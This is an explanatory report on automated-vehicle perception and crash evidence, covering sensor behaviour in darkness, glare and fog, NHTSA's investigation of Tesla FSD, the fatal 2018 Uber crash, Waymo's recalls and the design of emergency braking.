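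Waymo's longer record allows a rough check with more crashes. The human benchmark is 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and the human driver would have been in front in about half of them, or 85. Waymo's robotaxis had 88 such crashes, including those where the robotaxi was in front and those where it was behind. In Teoh and colleagues' study, the robotaxi was in front in 13 of 15 such crashes between two vehicles. If the same split holds for the longer record, other drivers hit Waymo's robotaxis from behind in about 76 injury crashes, roughly 10 per cent fewer than the 85 for human drivers. Even this small reduction may be only because many of the robotaxis were empty. For airbag crashes, which do not depend on passengers, the same method gives about 29 for both Waymo and human drivers.

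On this estimate, other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars about as often as they rear-end other cars. Almost all of the reduction in front-to-rear crashes comes from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle ahead. There is no sign that cautious braking gets them hit from behind much more often than human-driven cars.

Some crashes may still happen because a robotaxi stops when the driver behind does not expect it. Jang checked for this and found that 52 per cent of the automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65 per cent of human-driven ones. Jang took this as a sign that unusual braking was not distorting the results. But a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it, so the lower figure is also compatible with harder braking. Speed and braking data from the seconds before each crash would be a better test.

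In other kinds of crash, automated vehicles were stationary much more often than human-driven ones. When two vehicles travelling in the same direction scraped sides, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. For vehicles on crossing roads, the figures were 20 and 0.4 per cent. The automated vehicle may have stopped to avoid a collision and been unable to get out of the way in some of these cases, and may have stopped in an awkward place in others, but the percentages do not show how often each happened.

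### An experiment with merging

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) tested whether people find it harder to share the road with an automated car. The researchers put 20 drivers, in pairs, into a virtual-reality simulator. One car was on a highway and the other was merging from a ramp, with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The researchers told the participants they would meet only each other, but in half of the trials a computer drove the other car.

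The computer chose its manoeuvres using a published method that predicts how a human driver will respond to each option. Each driver completed 40 trials, divided equally between the highway and the ramp and between human and automated partners.

There were three collisions in 400 trials with a human partner and 11 in 400 trials with the automated car. Scarì and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the automated car was more dangerous, and it does not show that the two were equally safe.

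Other measures showed clearer differences. Drivers spent significantly longer looking at the other car when a computer was driving it, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort. Drivers also reported feeling safe less often at the end of the merge. Each kind of driver had its own car colour, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One described "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour" in the automated cars. Seven of the 13 said they responded more cautiously, while five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead.

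These results do not apply directly to Waymo. Its robotaxis use different software, and the researchers had to retune the published method for their simulator. Most participants were students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, and their average age was about 26. But the simulated car had no cameras or lidar that could fail, so the drivers' difficulty in predicting what it would do came from how it moved.

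## Darkness, glare and rain, and the investigation of Tesla's cameras

The sensors' advantage over the eye should be largest at night, when low beams show a human driver only about 75 metres of road. That advantage comes mainly from lidar and radar. A car with only cameras depends on the same headlights as its driver, and low sun or fog can blind the cameras and the driver at once. Tesla sells such cars, and since October 2024 NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was running in glare, fog or dust.

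### What darkness and weather do to each sensor

Darkness impairs cameras, but not lidar or radar, because a camera then collects too little light. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs moving objects, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. Headlights help less as distance grows, because a pedestrian at 100 metres receives about a quarter of the light that reaches one at 50 metres.

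Low sun gives a camera too much light. Overexposed pixels record plain white, and whatever was in that part of the picture disappears. Light also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, which lowers the contrast in the rest of the picture. Radar works normally in these conditions. A lidar has a filter that admits only wavelengths close to its own laser's, so sunlight shortens its range somewhat but rarely blinds it.

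Fog and dust scatter light out of the line of sight. The contrast between an object and its background falls with distance as

C = C₀·e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Visibility usually means the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. With visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so its echo from the same object drops to about 5 per cent of its strength in clear air, and droplets near the sensor send back false echoes. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, and they pass through almost unaffected. Raindrops are closer to that size, so heavy rain does weaken radar.

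Dirt on a camera lens hides part of the view, and dirt on a lidar's window weakens both the outgoing pulse and the echo. Radar works through a plastic bumper and a thin layer of dry dirt, though wet snow or ice can block it.

These differences are why vehicles combine sensors. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 100, a radar misses one in 20, and the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss only one pedestrian in 2,000. Combining them helps much less if fog causes most of the misses in both. Pairing a camera with a lidar therefore works well in darkness and glare but poorly in fog, where radar is a more useful addition. Adding a second camera helps very little with glare if both cameras face the sun.

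### How far software can reliably detect things in rain

Bad weather makes detection less steady as well as shorter in range. Software may detect a distant car in one image, lose it in the next and find it again in the third. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, proposed a measure of the furthest distance at which detection is still reliable. They score each image by multiplying the software's confidence that the object is there by the accuracy of the box it draws around the object. The accuracy is the area that the drawn box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The measure is then

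PCD = max{x : P(y > y₀) > p₀}

where x is the distance, y is the score, y₀ is the lowest acceptable score and p₀ is the required probability of exceeding it. With both thresholds at 0.5, the PCD is the furthest distance at which the software has a better than even chance of scoring above 0.5. To estimate that chance, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the scores and measure how widely the scores scatter around it at different distances. They also average the PCD over many pairs of thresholds to give each model a single figure.

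Researchers tested five published object detectors on camera images from a track in Virginia where towers produce artificial rain. The objects were a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian, at distances of about 4 to 250 metres. The table gives the mean of the five detectors' average distances, calculated from the published results, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Conditions | Car | Pedestrian |
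|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80 m (60–105) | 22 m (14–27) |
| Rain by day | 61 m (43–87) | 19 m (8–35) |
| Rain at night | 23 m (4–37) | 12 m (5–24) |
| Rain at night, street lights | 29 m (5–37) | 7 m (3–14) |

For the car, daytime rain cut the detection distance by about a quarter, and darkness then cut the remaining distance by more than 60 per cent. The researchers made no runs on a dry night, so they could not measure the effect of darkness alone. Street lights helped most of the five detectors find the car but made all five worse at finding the pedestrian dummy. The lights may have reduced the dummy's contrast with the background.

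Under Schoettle's assumptions, an automated vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop on a dry road and about 35 metres on a wet one. On a clear day, four of the five detectors recognised the pedestrian at an average distance of more than 19 metres. In the rain, none of their average distances reached 35 metres.

The distances would be longer with the lower thresholds that Jiang and colleagues recommend for emergency braking, where missing a person is worse than a false alarm. They also used the detectors without retraining and judged each image separately, whereas a car's software can carry information from one image to the next. The rain was extreme, at 64 millimetres an hour according to the main text, although the supplement gives 20 and 40. Few of the pedestrian images from rainy daylight were taken at close range, which may be why one detector appeared to do better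 in rain than in sunshine. The experiment suggests that detection is much less reliable in rain and darkness, but its distances do not apply directly to any car on sale.

### Automatic braking for pedestrians at night

Automatic emergency braking is driver assistance that brakes when a collision is imminent, usually using a camera, a radar or both. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested four production cars and found their pedestrian braking ineffective at night. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS examined real crashes in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). Cars with the system had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but Cicchino found no reduction on dark roads without street lights. This matters because about three-quarters of the pedestrian deaths that Combs and colleagues studied happened in darkness or low light.

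In 2022, the IIHS introduced a night test in which cars approach a dummy on an unlit track with low beams and then with high beams. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit at all. Some passed, so the problem could be solved with equipment already on sale. The institute has since required good results at night for its highest safety award.

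In a later IIHS experiment, published in January 2025, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in more than four-fifths of the runs, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothing make a person more visible to human drivers, but they did not help the Honda or the Mazda. Software trained on people in ordinary clothing may not recognize bright strips on a dark body as a person.

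In April 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new passenger vehicles. The systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The rule sets a performance standard but lets manufacturers choose the sensors, so a car with only cameras can comply. The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025, arguing that the requirements were not practicable with available technology.

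### Crashes at dawn and dusk

The best-known finding about light and automated vehicles comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (2024), which matched crashes of automated vehicles with similar crashes of human drivers and compared the circumstances. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash than human drivers in most conditions, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn and dusk and about twice as high in turns. The researchers suggested that shadows, reflections and changing light interfere with the sensors.

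The comparison cannot establish this, because it had no data on distance driven in each condition. It measured the share of each vehicle type's crashes that happened at dusk. If test fleets did more of their driving at dusk than other cars, the odds would rise even if the sensors worked perfectly. Crashes at dawn and dusk are also a small part of any sample, and companies had to report minor contacts that human drivers would not report.

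Later evidence suggests the opposite about turns, which made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes in most of Jang's comparisons. The evidence on light has changed little, because Teoh and colleagues also lacked the mileage data to calculate the risk in the dark. The figure of 5.25 is better treated as a reason to collect mileage data by hour of day than as a measure of how badly automated vehicles handle twilight.

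### A death in low sun in Arizona

Shortly after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. According to KQED, two people in a Toyota 4Runner stopped and got out to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit their car and one of them, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene. The Tesla was running Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software.

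TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that blinding sun had caused the earlier crash. Carscoops describes video from the Tesla in which direct sunlight obscures the road ahead, and EnergyCapitalHTX reports that the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms.

Driver assistance relies on a human to catch the software's mistakes. This protection is weakest in low sun, because the glare that hides the road from a forward camera also dazzles the driver who is supposed to take over. Radar would have worked normally in that light, and lidar nearly so, but they might still not have saved Story. Many car radars ignore echoes from stationary objects at highway speed because bridges and signs constantly produce them, and a person standing beside a large metal vehicle is hard to distinguish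 from it. A sensor that measured the parked Toyota's shape and distance would at least have given the software data it could use to brake.

### Whether the software knows that it cannot see

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes, including the one that killed Story and another that injured someone. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency asked whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars at the time.

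On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, typically precedes a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also narrows the suspected defect to the program in Tesla's software that is supposed to detect when conditions have degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this program fails to detect the problem or warns too late.

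In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the program did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed similar crashes, in all of which the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A warning is useful only if it leaves the driver time to react. Schoettle puts an alert driver's reaction time at 1.6 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 46 metres. A driver who has been letting the software drive may need longer.

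Tesla began work on an improved version of the program on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know in March when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and listed six more recent incidents to examine.

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars does not give a crash rate, because NHTSA did not have the distance driven with the software on in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that limits Tesla described in how it stores and labels its data may have led to under-reporting.

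On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the software takes to recognise that the view is obscured, and then to alert the driver. The inquiry largely excludes ordinary rain and darkness, because NHTSA reasons that wipers and headlights may deal with them. The investigation will therefore reveal little about normal night driving.

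Several requests concern what drivers are told about the system. NHTSA asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A company can have a good reason to soften a warning, since drivers learn to ignore one that sounds too often, but a quieter alert is also easier to miss. NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and asked whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its trouble in fog, rain and direct sun.

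Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers, including those on the individual crashes, to 23 September. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

### The argument over cameras alone

Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. Musk's best-known argument is that people drive with eyesight alone, so cameras should be enough for a car. The argument has some merit, because engineers designed roads for eyesight, and only a camera can read a sign or the colour of a traffic light. A car's cameras also cover every direction at once.

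Musk's second argument is that sensors can disagree. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an open road, the software has to choose between them. A car that always followed the radar would brake for bridges and stray echoes, but the radar would be pointless if the camera always overrode it. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese summary of the dispute, Musk considers this ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars before dropping it.

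Tesla also says it has improved the cameras. According to NHTSA, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. A camera's software normally processes the raw measurements into a picture for people to view, which can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. Working from the raw measurements would preserve more of that detail, but it cannot restore what a saturated pixel never recorded or what mud on the glass has hidden. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results. According to TTNews, Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had also changed cameras on older cars.

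The best argument for using cameras alone is that a car can slow down when it cannot see far. On a wet road in fog, with 50 metres of visibility, a computer with Schoettle's reaction time could stop a car from about 60 km/h within the distance it can see. A camera-only car that kept to that speed would be slow but would not hit a stationary vehicle. 试驾备忘录 reports that the software version released in November 2026 changed how the car chooses its speed in bad weather.

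But this requires the software to know that visibility is down to 50 metres, and NHTSA doubts that it can. A camera facing thick fog may record a smooth grey scene with no vehicles, and the software has to work out from that image alone whether the road is empty or hidden. If the car also had radar, an echo from 80 metres away where the camera shows nothing would indicate that the camera has failed. In this case, disagreement between the sensors, which Musk treats as a danger, would give the driver a necessary warning.

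The comparison with human eyesight is also weaker than it sounds, because human drivers crash in glare and fog. In Arizona, sun glare had caused one collision before the Tesla arrived. A car whose cameras only matched the human eye would have similar crashes, unless its computer reacted faster or drove more slowly.

Lidar and radar add parts that can break, and the software must decide when to discount each sensor. Price used to be a strong objection to lidar but is now a weaker one. Newsday still describes lidar, which Musk has dismissed as unnecessary, as the more expensive method, but 试驾备忘录 puts its price in China on the order of a thousand yuan (about $140) and reports that cars costing around 100,000 yuan have begun to carry one. Conflicting sensors are also a real problem, but Waymo's statistics show that a fleet can combine cameras, lidar and radar and still crash much less than human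 drivers.

Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has asked for all the messages, tests and reports behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects the request to the decision to remove radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays Electrek's reporting, adds that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who had warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras. Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no good enough radar was available. Imaging radars are now common, so that reason is much weaker. The test records that NHTSA requested might show how often radar would have prevented a crash, which can't be judged from the document's title.

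In glare, fog and dust, the argument for adding a second kind of sensor is stronger than the argument for relying on cameras alone. A car with only cameras may still be no more dangerous than a human driver if its software detects early enough that the cameras cannot see and slows the car enough.

### What Tesla's crash figures can show

Tesla's own figures do not settle the dispute. Most of them describe supervised driving, where either the software or the person who took over may have prevented a crash. Drivers also choose when to use the software, and many will switch it off in thick fog. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla receives no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications equipment, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from the figures.

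Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in each car who could intervene, so miles driven that way are not evidence about driverless operation. In September 2026 Tesla added a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A month later NHTSA put Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

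Crash rates measured over few miles are uncertain. In Waymo's cities, the human benchmark is nearly four injury crashes per million miles. If a fleet had two such crashes in its first million driverless miles, its true rate could be anywhere from about 6 per cent of the human rate to almost double it. More miles would narrow that range, and 1,000 busy cars would accumulate them quickly.

Even a precise crash rate would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because Tesla and Waymo also differ in their software, maps, streets and speeds. If Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often, the cause might be their planning software. They might also match Waymo's rate only because they seldom drove in fog or low sun. Suspending service in bad weather protects passengers, but the crash record then doesn't show how well the cameras work in that weather. The detection distances that NHTSA has requested for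 fog, smoke and glare would be more direct evidence, particularly if another company published the same measurements for a car with lidar and radar.

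## The pedestrian whom Uber's test car detected but did not recognise

In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did detect her, at three times the distance it needed to stop.

Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and had working street lights. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted for automated driving. It was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, with a human operator at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

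### The last 5.6 seconds

The car carried a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. To predict where an object would go, it combined the object's recent positions with a typical goal for that label, such as following the lane. The table shows how the software interpreted its detections of Herzberg. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact come from the NTSB, and the others are calculated from the car's recorded speed.

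| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still |
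| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions. Without them, it could not calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Until the last second and a half, both predictions placed her outside the car's path. She was actually walking briskly across the road and covered about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds.

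The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of Herzberg, the side towards which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer steer around her, and it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that a false alarm would not make it brake violently. During that second the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

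When the second ended, the car was about 4 metres from Herzberg. Uber's design allowed hard braking at that point only if it could still prevent the collision. Because braking could not, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had slowed by about 5 mph since first detecting her, mainly for a planned right turn.

### What a longer range would have changed

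At first detection the car was travelling at 19.8 metres per second. With Schoettle's half-second reaction time for a computer and full braking on a dry road, its stopping distance was

d = 19.8 × 0.5 + 19.8²/(2 × 0.8 × 9.81) ≈ 35 metres

The car had 107 metres in which to stop, and an alert human driver with a reaction time of 1.6 seconds would have needed about 57. Uber limited how hard and how abruptly its software could brake, but even within those limits the car could have stopped in about 51 metres. It had until about 2.7 seconds before impact to begin responding, or 1.9 seconds with full braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late to stop, but full braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 30 mph.

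More sensing range would have made little difference. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation when the radar detected her, so at her average pace she had been on the road for about two seconds. Detecting her as she stepped off the kerb would have given the car those two extra seconds, but it already had enough time to avoid her. Its long-range radar could already reach 180 metres.

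A human driver could probably have seen Herzberg from further away than the car detected her. Four days after the crash, police recreated the scene with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. A second officer, driving the same car at 5 mph, could see the first from 194 metres. The low speed and knowing what to look for made this easier, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The distance is much longer than the 75 metres that Schoettle assumed for low beams because there were street lights.

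Prediction failed most clearly, as IIHS also noted in its study of crash causes. The software labelled Herzberg a bicycle for about a second, starting when she was 50 metres away. That error need not have been fatal, since a car also has to stop for a bicycle crossing its path, but the software assumed that a bicycle would follow the lane. The right label might not have been enough, because the software assumed that pedestrians had a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, provided that the label stayed the same. If the software had kept Herzberg's past positions, they would have revealed her sideways movement under any label.

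Poor recognition contributed to the crash because the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, cite this crash and argue that tests of perception software should pay more attention to whether classifications stay consistent over time. Many standard scores are calculated from one image at a time, so they would not penalise the change of label itself.

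### The operator and the factory brakes

Uber relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. In the three minutes before the crash, she had looked down 23 times. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the video of what operators were doing. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine that usually works.

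The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have identified her as a hazard at 50 metres and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get out of its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a night-time crash. Still, the simulation suggests that a simpler system with less than half the warning distance of Uber's could have saved her.

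After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

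### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo has recalled its software after collisions with a towed truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. Nobody was hurt. The company owns all the affected cars, so it could update them itself, and it did so before filing each recall.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo does not say what the prediction was, but a vehicle facing backwards would normally go somewhere quite different if it were not under tow. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and the update reduced the risk of the same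 misprediction, though Waymo does not explain how. Because the cars share one program, they are all likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, as the second collision shows, but one update can correct them all.

The pole collision happened on 21 May 2024, also in Phoenix, when an empty car was pulling over in an alley to collect a passenger. The Robot Report wrote that wooden poles stood along both sides, level with the road rather than behind a kerb, and that the car hit one at 8 mph. At that speed it could have stopped in less than 3 metres. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the car could detect such a pole but give it a "low damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles, added the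 missing edges to the map and recalled 672 vehicles. The blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) raises the question of how such a score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Part of the answer may be that the fault caused a collision only when several conditions coincided, including that the pole lay in the car's intended path and that there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

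Collisions with gates and chains continued for longer. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2024). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. It attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the barrier, but does not give a count for each cause. Failed detection is a plausible cause for chains, which are thin enough to fall between a lidar's dots. In December 2024 Waymo finished installing an update that it says made such collisions much less likely, and it recalled 1,212 vehicles the following May. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the pole and gate recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*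 (2025).

The update did not prevent every such collision. According to a crash report filed with NHTSA, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park in July 2025, then moved forward at about 2 mph and touched it. The car had evidently detected something, since it stopped, so the mistake was probably in the decision to proceed.

### Braking for objects that the software cannot name

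*Detecting What Matters* (2025) explains that a detector trained on a fixed list of objects may miss an object that isn't on the list, or confidently mislabel it. No list can be complete. The paper's example is a narrow street in Naples or Barcelona, where almost anything might have fallen from a building.

An alternative is to brake for any solid object in the car's path, whatever it is. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, designed an emergency brake of this kind with its own lidar and computer, separate from the main driving software. It works in three stages:

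1. From the planned path, the program calculates the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over, including the extra width that the corners need in a bend. The strip is as long as the car's stopping distance plus a safety margin.
2. It discards every lidar dot outside the strip and groups the rest into objects, ignoring very small ones.
3. If an object has only just appeared, the car brakes once the object has been in the strip for two scans in a row, or immediately if it is wide and very close. Once the program has a reliable measurement of the object's speed, the car brakes only if the object will still be in the way when the car arrives and braking can hardly wait any longer.

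In simulations at up to 30 km/h, the car never hit an obstacle at the edge of its path. With a simpler strip that did not follow the bend properly, the car detected the obstacle every time but still hit it in 36 per cent of runs, because it often did so too late.

Such a brake would suit poles and gates, which do not move into the car's path at the last moment. It would have helped Herzberg less, because she entered the car's path only about 1.5 seconds before impact. Full braking from then on would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 22 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to predict that she would cross its path while she was still in another lane.

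A car that brakes for everything it detects will sometimes brake for obstacles that aren't there. A lidar that scans ten times a second gives the software 36,000 chances an hour to make this mistake. If, for illustration, one scan in a million produced a false obstacle, each car would brake hard for nothing about once every 28 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would do so about 36 times an hour. Waiting for a second scan removes many of these errors but delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which Uber's car would have travelled 2 metres. Uber's one-second delay served the same purpose, but the car travelled almost 19 metres in that time.

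False braking can injure people. According to NHTSA, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 because they could brake hard unexpectedly, for example when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. In its closing summary of the investigation, the agency counted four collisions to which Zoox vehicles contributed. All involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries.

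Whether to brake therefore depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an object is dangerous to hit, H the harm of hitting it if it is, and B the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

p·H > (1 − p)·B

If hitting the object would be 100 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the chance that the object is solid is above about 1 per cent. The harm from needless braking depends on the situation. It was close to zero for the Waymo car in the Phoenix alley, which was moving at 8 mph with no passengers or other road users involved, so even a small chance that the pole was solid justified stopping. The harm is much greater on a highway with a car close behind.

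Current systems mostly try to make this judgement rather than brake for everything. Aurora gives unexplained objects scores that should make a truck avoid a cinder block but not swerve for a small plastic bag. Its software also identifies a tumbleweed as soft, so a truck that cannot change lanes can drive over it. Waabi's *TriO* predicts which parts of the space around the vehicle are solid, now and in the near future, and has detected an excavator, fallen traffic cones and an open car door. The pole collision shows the risk of scoring objects by the harm they would do, because a car can detect something solid, score it too low and drive into it.

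Unfamiliar objects also remain difficult to find. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a small model in the car that flags doubtful objects and sends them to a larger model in the cloud. At the chosen setting, the small model found 83 per cent of familiar objects and 71 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A more sensitive setting would find more unfamiliar objects but raise more false alarms about familiar ones.

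When a car's software cannot identify an object with confidence, the car can also slow down gently before it has to choose between braking hard and not braking. This has little downside if the object turns out to be harmless, and a longer recognition or sensing range gives the car more time to do it. By 3.9 seconds before impact, Uber's software had already changed Herzberg's label twice, which was itself a reason for caution. If the car had braked gently in response, at 2 m/s², it would have reached her path 0.6 seconds later than it did, at about 27 mph, and she would have walked about another metre by then.

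## A child hidden behind a parked car in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an SUV hid a nine-year-old girl from the sensors of a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, so the robotaxi had only about one second to respond to her. By comparison, Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the robotaxi dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. Now empty, it turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth on the kerb side, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind the fourth, a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi braked, but she had only almost crossed its path from the left when the area around its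 front right headlight struck her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

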